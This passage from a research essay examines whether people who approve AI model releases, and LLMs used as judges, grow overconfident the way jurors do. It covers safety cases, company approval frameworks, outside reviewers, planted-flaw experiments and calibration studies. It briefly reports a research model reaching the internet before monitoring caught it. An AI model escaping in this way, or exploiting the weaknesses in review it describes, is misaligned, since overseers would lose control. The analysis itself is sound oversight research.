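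Assurance 2.0 also allows assessors to apply a correction factor or override a calculation, for instance to account for a remaining doubt. This is reasonable, because the formulas often give implausibly low totals. But a reviewer who is already convinced that the model is safe and sees a total of 20% will probably find a reason to raise it.

### The Nimrod and its safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence's project team had drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the safety case was full of errors and had missed the key dangers. He thought a careful one would have identified the fire risk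 and prevented the loss.

Haddon-Cave found that the people involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for thirty years. They treated the safety case as paperwork that would confirm this.

The inquiry is strong evidence that a safety case can reassure people who should be worried, but weaker evidence of coherence shifts. A juror whose reading of the evidence has shifted has at least studied it, whereas much of Haddon-Cave's criticism was that people had not. For example, the engineers listed some hazards and then left them unresolved. An inquiry into one crash also cannot show how often safety cases mislead, because flights that land safely do not lead to inquiries.

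Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People tend to look for evidence that confirms what they already believe, so an engineer who has to argue that a system is safe will look for signs of safety. Leveson would rather engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they traditionally do when they analyse hazards.

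The experiment in which Simon, Snow and Read assigned people a verdict supports her. Its relevance to juries was doubtful, but it applies much better to someone writing a safety case, who knows from the start what the conclusion has to be.

Calculating how much confidence an assurance argument deserves may not help. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed techniques in *An investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments* (2017). Supporters had mostly published worked examples with plausible answers, without testing the techniques in experiments or against past cases. Graydon and Holloway constructed examples in which the same techniques gave implausible answers. They advised against relying on any of the techniques to approve a critical system until someone had validated that technique.

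Defenders of safety cases can reply that the Nimrod's was simply a bad one. Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the practice, but make the documents shorter and call them "risk cases". Bloomfield and Rushby also share some of the doubts about numbers, and accept that reliable absolute probabilities may often be impossible to get.

They counter confirmation bias mainly by making people search for "defeaters", which are specific reasons why a claim might be false. If a reviewer raises a defeater and investigation neither confirms nor refutes it, the claim counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that rests on it, up to the claim that the system is safe. This is stricter than a jury trial, where a juror can decide that a doubt she can't resolve is too small to matter.

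Somebody still has to decide when a defeater has been refuted, and a team that is nearly ready to release a model will find refutations persuasive. Barrett and colleagues therefore want outsiders whose explicit job is to find flaws. This is more promising than asking authors to criticise themselves, because an outside challenger starts from a different view. Carbone's mock jurors were arguing against their own view when they wrote down the other side's objections, and they shifted just as much.

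### Simon's premises, applied to approval

Simon's argument about trials starts from the premise that a fact-finder applies the standard of proof to how sure she feels. OpenAI's wording is very close to this, because its advisory group recommends release when the group finds itself confident. Anthropic's wording, "strong argument", is further from a feeling because other people can examine an argument, although a reader still has to find it strong. The executive who decides may see only a summary of the argument. Barrett and colleagues recommend showing confidence visually to executives without a technical background, and software for Assurance 2.0 already colours each claim by how confident the assessors are. An executive who sees only these colours has little chance to notice that a doubt has faded from one draft to the next.

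His next premise is that confidence rises as the decision forms. Approval may well be more susceptible to this than a trial. The Quest students started with only slight leanings, but an AI company trains a model in order to use it. OpenAI also starts work on safeguards for a dangerous capability before it has formally decided that the model has one. This is sensible planning, but it means that by the time the reviewers meet, people have spent months making a release possible, and most of the discussion the reviewers hear will be about how to release the model safely.

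Past approvals may have the same effect. OpenAI expects most releases to need few safeguards beyond those it has already used, so reviewers often judge something similar to what they approved last time. A good record is evidence of safety, as the Nimrod's thirty years of flying were, but a new model may be dangerous in ways its predecessors were not.

Barrett and colleagues compare a safety case to a weather forecast. If it has rained on one in twenty of the days for which a forecaster predicted sun, people can be 95% confident the next time she predicts it. Reviewers of AI models have no such record to show whether their rising confidence tracks the evidence. Catastrophes are rare, each generation of models differs from the last, and a model that causes no disaster may still have been unsafe. Jurors seldom learn whether they were right either, but researchers can at least compare thousands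 of trials.

Tests can underestimate what a model can do, because testers may fail to draw out some of its abilities. OpenAI therefore treats a test result as a minimum estimate. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities, such as letting the model reason step by step. It judged the risk from this and other lapses to be minimal. That was probably correct, since the models of 2024 were much weaker than today's, but the company was judging how much its own mistakes mattered.

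The argument's last premise, that nobody compensates for inflated confidence, fits AI developers less well than courts. OpenAI adds safety margins when it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. A court that did the same would acquit whenever it couldn't exclude innocence. But the margins are meant to cover gaps in testing, not inflated confidence, and the person who decides whether a model could have crossed the threshold may be the one whose reading of the evidence has shifted.

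Inflated confidence also does more harm when the standard is strict. Kaplan's formula applies to approval if the two errors are releasing a dangerous model and holding back a safe one. If the first is 999 times as bad as the second, reviewers should be 99.9% sure that a model is safe. A reviewer who doubles the log-odds feels that sure when the evidence supports only 96.9%. The chance that the model is dangerous is then 3.1% instead of 0.1%, about thirty times as high as the standard allows. Under the 95% standard in the earlier example, the same inflation made the chance of error only about four times as high. So if approvers inflate their confidence as much as mock jurors seem to, the argument matters more for a catastrophic risk than for a theft.

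The standard may also change. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI can relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first conclude that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Scurich's mock jurors lowered their thresholds, apparently without noticing. A public and deliberate change is better, but the company would be deciding how cautious to be while under competitive pressure.

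### What reviewers can do that jurors cannot

A judge would not let someone serve on a jury if they had collected the evidence and stood to profit from the verdict. At an AI company, the same organisation builds the model, runs many of the tests, writes up the results, decides whether to release the model and earns money from the release. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, welcomes the transparency of Anthropic's risk reports in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, but notes that they still largely rely on self-reporting.

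But reviewers have powers that jurors lack. OpenAI's advisory group can ask for more evidence, while a jury has to decide on what the lawyers present. In August 2026, OpenAI warned that its model Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its framework. After further tests, the company announced in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level and therefore needed stronger safeguards.

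This is good evidence that reviewers can reach an expensive and unwelcome conclusion. It isn't a clean test of coherence shifts, because the company already suspected that Astra was dangerous and the new results supported that suspicion. Reviewing a model that everyone expected to pass would be a harder test.

The board's safety committee has used its powers too. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes court testimony by the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, that the committee twice "formally requested a delay of models". He also testified that on many other occasions it asked for information or more data before its final review.

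More testing corrects an overconfident reviewer only if she lets the results count against her. Suppose a dangerous model has a 30% chance of passing any one test, and the reviewer can order up to three independent tests. If she explains away each failure and stops at the first pass, the chance that she clears the model is

1 − 0.7³ = 0.66.

A reviewer who said beforehand what each result would mean, and then counted all three results, would be much harder to mislead. OpenAI sets some test-score thresholds in advance, which helps for this reason, although its reviewers may still weigh them against other evidence.

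Unlike a jury, which can't convict someone provisionally, a company can also approve a model in steps. OpenAI lets its own staff use a model before the public does, and the reviewers learn from how it behaves in ordinary work. A company can also limit a release to vetted customers, and it can withdraw a model that it runs on its own computers.

Under Kaplan's formula, a reviewer needs less confidence to approve a system if the decision can be reversed, because a mistake then does less harm. How much less depends on how quickly the company notices a problem and acts. According to 日本時事新聞, a research model at OpenAI reached the internet on 20 September 2026, and the company's monitoring detected it within 15 minutes. A person began checking three minutes later, and the company stopped the work two and a half hours after that. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models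 until 1 October. OpenAI can now cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop, but somebody has to decide that an alarm is serious enough to give the order. A company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download.

Outside reviewers could offset some of the developers' interest in release. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to be independent of the company's shareholders, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. OpenAI has begun bringing assessors from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce into the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes the arrangement, which includes rules on conflicts of interest and on settling disputes.

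How much outside reviewers help depends on what evidence they can get. A reviewer who reads a finished risk report is in much the same position as an appeal judge reading a trial record, because insiders have already chosen and interpreted the evidence. A reviewer who works inside the company and can run her own tests is in a better position. But she may come to share the assumptions of the people she works with, and she can be outvoted like a lone juror or have her advice ignored.

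### An experiment on approvers

Nobody appears to have measured coherence shifts in people who approve AI systems. The argument that the shifts occur in this group relies on laboratory studies of other people. Experienced reviewers might resist the shifts, as Carbone's public defenders seemed to.

Researchers could test this with models they know to be safe or dangerous. They might train forty small models, secretly plant a dangerous behaviour in half of them, run the same tests on all forty, and write a file on each. The participants should be people who assess AI systems professionally, such as evaluators at AI companies and outside auditors.

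Before seeing any file, each participant would rate some general claims in unrelated stories, as the Quest students did. One claim might be that a monitor that reads a model's reasoning will usually catch deception, and another might be that a shutdown system will work in an emergency. The participants would then read several files, rate the same claims halfway through and again after deciding, and estimate the probability that each model was safe.

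The researchers would randomize two things to separate coherence shifts from good reasoning. First, some files would include an especially reassuring result from a test of biological knowledge. This result has no bearing on whether the shutdown system works, so if participants who saw it rated the shutdown system higher, that would be a sign of a shift. Second, some participants would write the safety case themselves, others would receive a finished one, and a third group would be told to look for reasons to refuse. If Leveson is right, the participants who write the case should shift most towards approval.

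Because the researchers would know which models were dangerous, they could also measure calibration, which was not possible in the Quest experiment. If the reviewers' confidence was accurate, the argument would fail for this group, however much their ratings had moved. If only 81% of the models they rated 95% likely to be safe were safe, they would be inflating their confidence about as much as the imaginary jurors with a *k* of 2. Letting half of the participants order one more test would show whether they choose tests that could change their minds.

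Planted flaws may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. The experiment would also probably understate the pressure to approve, because nobody's product would depend on the answer. It could still give the first real estimate of *k* for this kind of decision. The researchers could also give the same files to AI models, which Barrett and colleagues suggest using in place of human experts to estimate the probabilities in a safety case.

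## Do AI models that judge evidence become overconfident in the same way?

AI developers also use language models to judge other models' work. According to *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025), these judges supply reward signals for training and rank models for deployment decisions. A developer might accept a verdict when the judge's confidence is high enough, or when the judge repeats the verdict often enough. Either rule works like a standard of proof based on confidence. If that confidence can rise without new evidence, weak work could pass a model reviewer much as weak cases may pass a jury.

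In several experiments, models' confidence did rise in this way. There is much less evidence that models reinterpret the evidence to fit a verdict.

### What a confident answer measures

Stated confidence is the figure a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Agreement across samples is the share of repeated runs that end in the same answer, which can vary because the software picks each word partly at random. Measured accuracy is the share of answers that are correct on cases with known answers. Only measured accuracy shows whether a threshold works. A company that accepts every verdict with a stated confidence of 95% still has to check how many of those verdicts are correct.

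Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) found in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that model judges' confidence significantly overstated how often they were correct.

A model's stated confidence may reflect its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and state their confidence. Later the models saw their answers again and chose between passing them on to a fictitious user and replying "I don't know". In GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B, stated confidence generally predicted that choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Given one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher stated confidence only 51% to 68% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The probabilities the models assigned to the answer options separated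 right from wrong answers better, at 62% to 80%. Stated confidence also tracked the later choice more closely than correctness in four reasoning models (models that write out their working before they answer), including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2.

A high confidence figure from these models therefore means something like "ready to submit this answer". This is uncomfortably similar to what "firmly convinced" means when a juror uses it to say she is ready to convict.

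### Showing a model its own answer

The clearest evidence that confidence can rise on its own comes from Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, 2,000 questions such as which of two latitudes belongs to the town of Ban Pa Sak. They then asked each question again, either showing the model its first answer or replacing that answer with "xx". Researchers couldn't hide a first answer from jurors in this way, because jurors remember their verdicts. Some versions also included invented advice from a second model.

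The researchers measured the model's confidence using the probabilities it gave to the two options, adjusted to match its accuracy on a large set of similar questions. They then compared its final confidence in its first answer with that of an ideal reasoner who started with the same confidence and gave the advice its proper weight. The table shows the average difference in percentage points.

| Advice | First answer hidden | First answer visible |
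|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +21 |
| Agrees with the first answer | +5 | +9 |
| Disagrees with the first answer | −30 | +9 |

When the model received no advice, showing it its own answer raised its confidence by 21 points, and it never switched to the other option. Since there was no advice to justify the increase, the added confidence was inflation.

When the researchers attributed the displayed answer to a different model, the resistance to switching disappeared. The model switched 33% of the time with that answer visible and 31% with it hidden. A good reasoner would give weight to another model's answer, which is new evidence, but not to a reminder of its own. GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early reasoning model, also tended to stick to answers they could see.

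The bottom row of the table complicates the comparison with jurors. When Gemma couldn't see its first answer, opposing advice moved its confidence about 2.6 times as far as it should have, while agreeing advice had roughly the right effect. Kahan's imaginary fact-finder would have explained the opposing advice away. So Gemma's confidence rose without the distorted reading of evidence that is supposed to cause the rise in people.

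A developer can easily avoid this kind of inflation by asking a fresh copy of the model for its confidence without showing it the earlier verdict.

### Debate and longer reasoning

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 three-round policy debates among ten models. After each round, each model privately rated its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the average rating should be 50%. The average rating started at 72.9% and rose to 83.3%. When models debated identical copies of themselves, it rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When the researchers told the models that both sides had an equal chance, it still rose from 50% to 57.1%.

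The opponent's arguments are new information, so any one model might have had a good reason to grow more confident. But the two sides can't both have had a good reason, and average confidence rose. The experiment is limited as a guide to model reviewers because each model was arguing for an assigned side. The same objection applied to the people to whom Simon, Snow and Read assigned a verdict.

Debate can also correct confident mistakes. *CRAwDAD* (2025) had Qwen3 and a second model debate questions about cause and effect. The models' confidence jumped once they agreed. But in 577 cases the debate corrected a wrong answer that the first model to speak had given with over 90% confidence. That count leaves out the confident errors that survived, so it doesn't show how often debate corrects them.

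A model can also become more confident while reasoning by itself. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) quotes a reasoning trace in which gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, went from "maybe in 2005" to "I am fairly sure it's 2005" without looking anything up, and the answer was wrong.

One trace is weak evidence, and the larger studies disagree. Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave models statements from the United Nations climate reports and asked how confident the scientists had been in each. Gemini 2.5 Flash's overconfidence grew from 6% to 21.3% as its reasoning budget increased. "Overconfidence" here means overestimating how sure the scientists were, which differs somewhat from being too sure of one's own answer. With a search tool, the model's accuracy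 was 88%, compared with at most 45% without one. But the reports print the scientists' confidence beside each statement, so the search may simply have found the answer.

*Reasoning about Uncertainty* (2025) looked at questions that models got wrong however long they reasoned. On these questions, more reasoning raised the calibration error by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. But any rise in confidence worsens calibration on wrong answers, even if the same rise would improve it on right ones. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models became better calibrated as they worked through a problem, although forcing them to continue past their usual stopping point did not reliably help further.

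These results are consistent if reasoning raises both confidence and accuracy at first, then confidence keeps rising after accuracy stops improving. I think this is the most likely explanation, but the studies used different tasks and models.

### A test that needs no answer key

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, measured the same problem without needing to know which answers were right. Their idea is that a rational person can't predict which way her own opinion will move. If she knew that she would be surer tomorrow, she should already be surer today. They therefore fitted the line

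change in belief = *M* × starting belief + a constant.

A rational reasoner has an *M* of about zero. A positive *M* means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned. With an *M* of 0.1, two beliefs that start 60 points apart, at 20% and 80%, will on average be 66 points apart after one step of reasoning. The two camps' ratings in the Quest experiment also moved apart, though much further.

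He and colleagues tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1 and V3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and Llama 4 Scout and Maverick. The models forecast events, judged contested opinions from an online forum, and decided whether a conference should accept scientific papers. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and estimated the belief it expressed. *M* was positive in 51 of the 54 setups in which a model reasoned alone. It averaged about 0.04 for forecasts, 0.09 for papers and 0.10 for opinions. Oddly, the three exceptions were all paper reviews in which the researchers prompted the model to keep its initial view.

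A positive *M* isn't always a mistake, since an underconfident model should become more confident. But in forecasting, setups with a larger *M* also made worse predictions, which suggests that the models became too confident. For papers, He and colleagues could not show this link. When two copies of a model debated a forecast instead, *M* was not significantly different from zero in any of the 18 setups.

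Paper review is the task most like approving an AI system, because in both the judge weighs other people's reports and has no answer to look up.

### Does a verdict change how a model reads the evidence?

To show a coherence shift, a researcher would have to ask a model to rate each piece of evidence before and after it gives a verdict. Nobody appears to have published such a test.

The closest evidence is about choices. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) describes earlier work in which models distorted neutral features to favour the option they had chosen. *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents* (2026) varied how well a forecast of tomorrow's temperature in Boston fitted a model's existing beliefs, and measured when the model accepted the forecast. This experiment tests whether a model accepts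 a new claim, not whether it then reinterprets old evidence.

*DERELAB* (2026) studied how models revise a conclusion when new facts count against it, and found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. On a measure where zero means no bias, Qwen3-32B scored 0.670 on one type of reasoning. With its thinking mode switched on, it scored 0.008. Urging people to think harder did not reduce their coherence shifts, so models may be easier to correct than people, at least on tidy logical problems.

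Mock-juror studies of models also don't test this question directly. *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026) measured the severity of models' verdicts, not their confidence. Models read a criminal case with and without a statement from the defendant, and often gave the same verdict either way. One GPT-4o mini juror that would have acquitted without the statement criticized the defendant's "position of privilege and manner" after reading it. The researchers compare the unchanged verdicts to human jurors who stick to a first impression, but a statement of regret is weak evidence of whether someone committed the crime, so ignoring it may be right.

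*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models, including GPT-5.1, decide legal cases after reading arguments from two model advocates. Occasionally a judge model named one party as the winner after reasoning that seemed to favour the other. This is the opposite of excessive coherence, but it suggests that reading a model's reasons may not be a reliable way to check its verdict.

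A reviewer that can choose its own tests may pick ones likely to confirm its first view. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) asked eleven models to discover a hidden rule about triples of numbers by proposing triples and learning whether each one followed the rule. The models often proposed triples that matched their current guess. Telling them to try to disprove the guess raised the success rate from 42% to 56%.

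A direct test would be easy to run. One group of fresh copies of a model could rate the six disputed points in the Quest case without deciding it, and another group could give a verdict before rating them. Because the copies have identical weights, the verdict would have caused any difference in ratings beyond chance. Researchers can never match groups of people that closely.

### Nine samples out of ten

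Suppose a company passes a safeguard only if it lets through at most ten attacks. A test report lists eight successful attacks in the first week and eight in the second, for a total of 16. The company has an AI model review the report ten times. In nine runs, the model mistakes the second figure for a repeat of the first, counts eight attacks and passes the safeguard. In the other run, it counts 16 and fails the safeguard. A majority vote would discard the only correct count and pass the safeguard with 90% agreement.

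Agreement among the runs would be strong evidence if they made their mistakes independently. If each then had a 40% chance of misreading the report, nine or more of the ten would misread it only about once in 600 times. But all ten runs use the same model and the same page, so they can share a mistake, like jurors who have heard the same witnesses. A hundred more runs would show more precisely how often the model reads the report this way, but not that the reading is wrong. MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models* says that repeating a prompt "measures self-confidence".

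*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often this happens, using 265,000 answers that members of a graduate class had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. The class had run a model 50 times on each question. The table shows results for GPQA Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions, under a rule that accepts an answer when at least 80% of the runs agree.

| Model | Answers the rule accepts | Accepted answers that are wrong |
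|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% |

GPT-4.1, the largest model, gave the most consistent answers but was no more accurate than GPT-4.1 mini. Out of 100 questions, the rule would accept about 37 wrong answers from GPT-4.1 and 22 from GPT-4.1 mini. A smaller check on Claude models found a similar pattern. Of the answers the rule accepted, 36% were wrong for Opus 4.7 and 20% for Sonnet 4.6. Stronger models now exist and some of the questions have faulty answer keys, so these figures are not reliable estimates of current error rates. But they show that an 80% threshold can let through very different shares of wrong answers depending on the model.

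Ding also found that answers with more agreement between runs were more often right in every comparison. A rule that stopped sampling once the runs agreed used 60% fewer samples with no loss of accuracy. It is therefore reasonable for a developer to use agreement to decide which cases need more work.

Better models may not solve the problem. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for wrong answers that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples. Larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many consistent errors, or slightly more. Detectors that rely on agreement among a model's answers performed about as well as guessing on the consistent errors, or worse.

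In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the effect of reasoning by switching the reasoning mode of two Qwen3 models on and off. On GPQA Diamond, the chance that two wrong answers from the 32B model matched rose from 61% to 74% with reasoning on. But reasoning also made wrong answers rarer, and for majority voting the two effects roughly cancelled out. For an acceptance threshold, reasoning therefore means fewer mistakes overall, but each remaining mistake is more likely to look like a consensus.

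*The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that more self-consistent models were more prone to known medical mistakes than less consistent models with similar test scores. Within a single model, though, consistency on a topic did not predict where the model would make mistakes.

A second model helps if it makes different mistakes, but the mistakes of models from different companies are not fully independent. In Tan and colleagues' study, when Qwen2.5-14B was consistently wrong, Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error only 9.6% of the time. Ding found more overlap. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on 14 questions and chose the same wrong option on ten of them, about twice as often as chance would predict. Ding's questions were harder and offered only three wrong options, which partly explains the difference.

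### Recalibrating a model reviewer

Recalibration replaces a model's stated confidence with the share of cases it got right at that confidence level when tested on cases with known answers. If a model was right in 81% of the test cases where it stated 95% confidence, the developer treats its next 95% as 81%.

Kumaran and colleagues did this with temperature scaling. For a choice between two options, this method divides the log-odds by a fixed number, which reverses the multiplication by *k* in the earlier illustration. The best divisor for Gemma 3 12B was 3.3, so a raw confidence of 99% corresponded to a corrected confidence of about 80%. A corrected confidence of 95% would have required a raw confidence of about 99.994%.

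A developer can measure a model's *k* once and apply it to every copy, which a court can't do with its jurors. But the measurement holds only under the conditions in which it was made. Gemma's 21 points of inflation appeared after the researchers had recalibrated it, because they had fitted the correction to first answers rather than to answers the model had already seen.

The correction may also fail on a new subject. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier research on judges' confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. Two related methods did not transfer well. Althoubi trained a combination of six confidence signals on one set of mathematics problems, but it brought no improvement on other subjects. Tan and colleagues trained detectors on a model's internal activity. These caught more of the model's consistent errors than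 agreement did, but most did worse on questions from a different set.

Recalibration also can't distinguish a confident right answer from an equally confident wrong one. If only 52% of GPT-4.1's high-agreement answers are right, an accurate correction lowers the confidence of all of them to 52%. Under a 95% standard, the model would then approve none of them, and the cases would go to a person, which is slow but is what the standard requires.

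The correct answer is known for mathematics problems, for forecasts after the event, and for files in which researchers have planted a flaw. Even with known answers, testing a model against a strict standard takes many cases. The model has to get 59 accepted cases right in a row before a developer can be 95% confident that its accuracy above the threshold is at least 95%. Showing at least 99.9% accuracy with the same confidence takes about 3,000 in a row. The test cases must also resemble the ones the model will judge in use.

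No such set of cases exists for the question of whether a new kind of AI system will cause a catastrophe. The martingale score can still show that a reviewer's confidence drifts towards its first impression, and a developer could use that as a warning. But the score measures only changes in confidence, so it would not flag a model that starts at 95% on a false answer and stays there.
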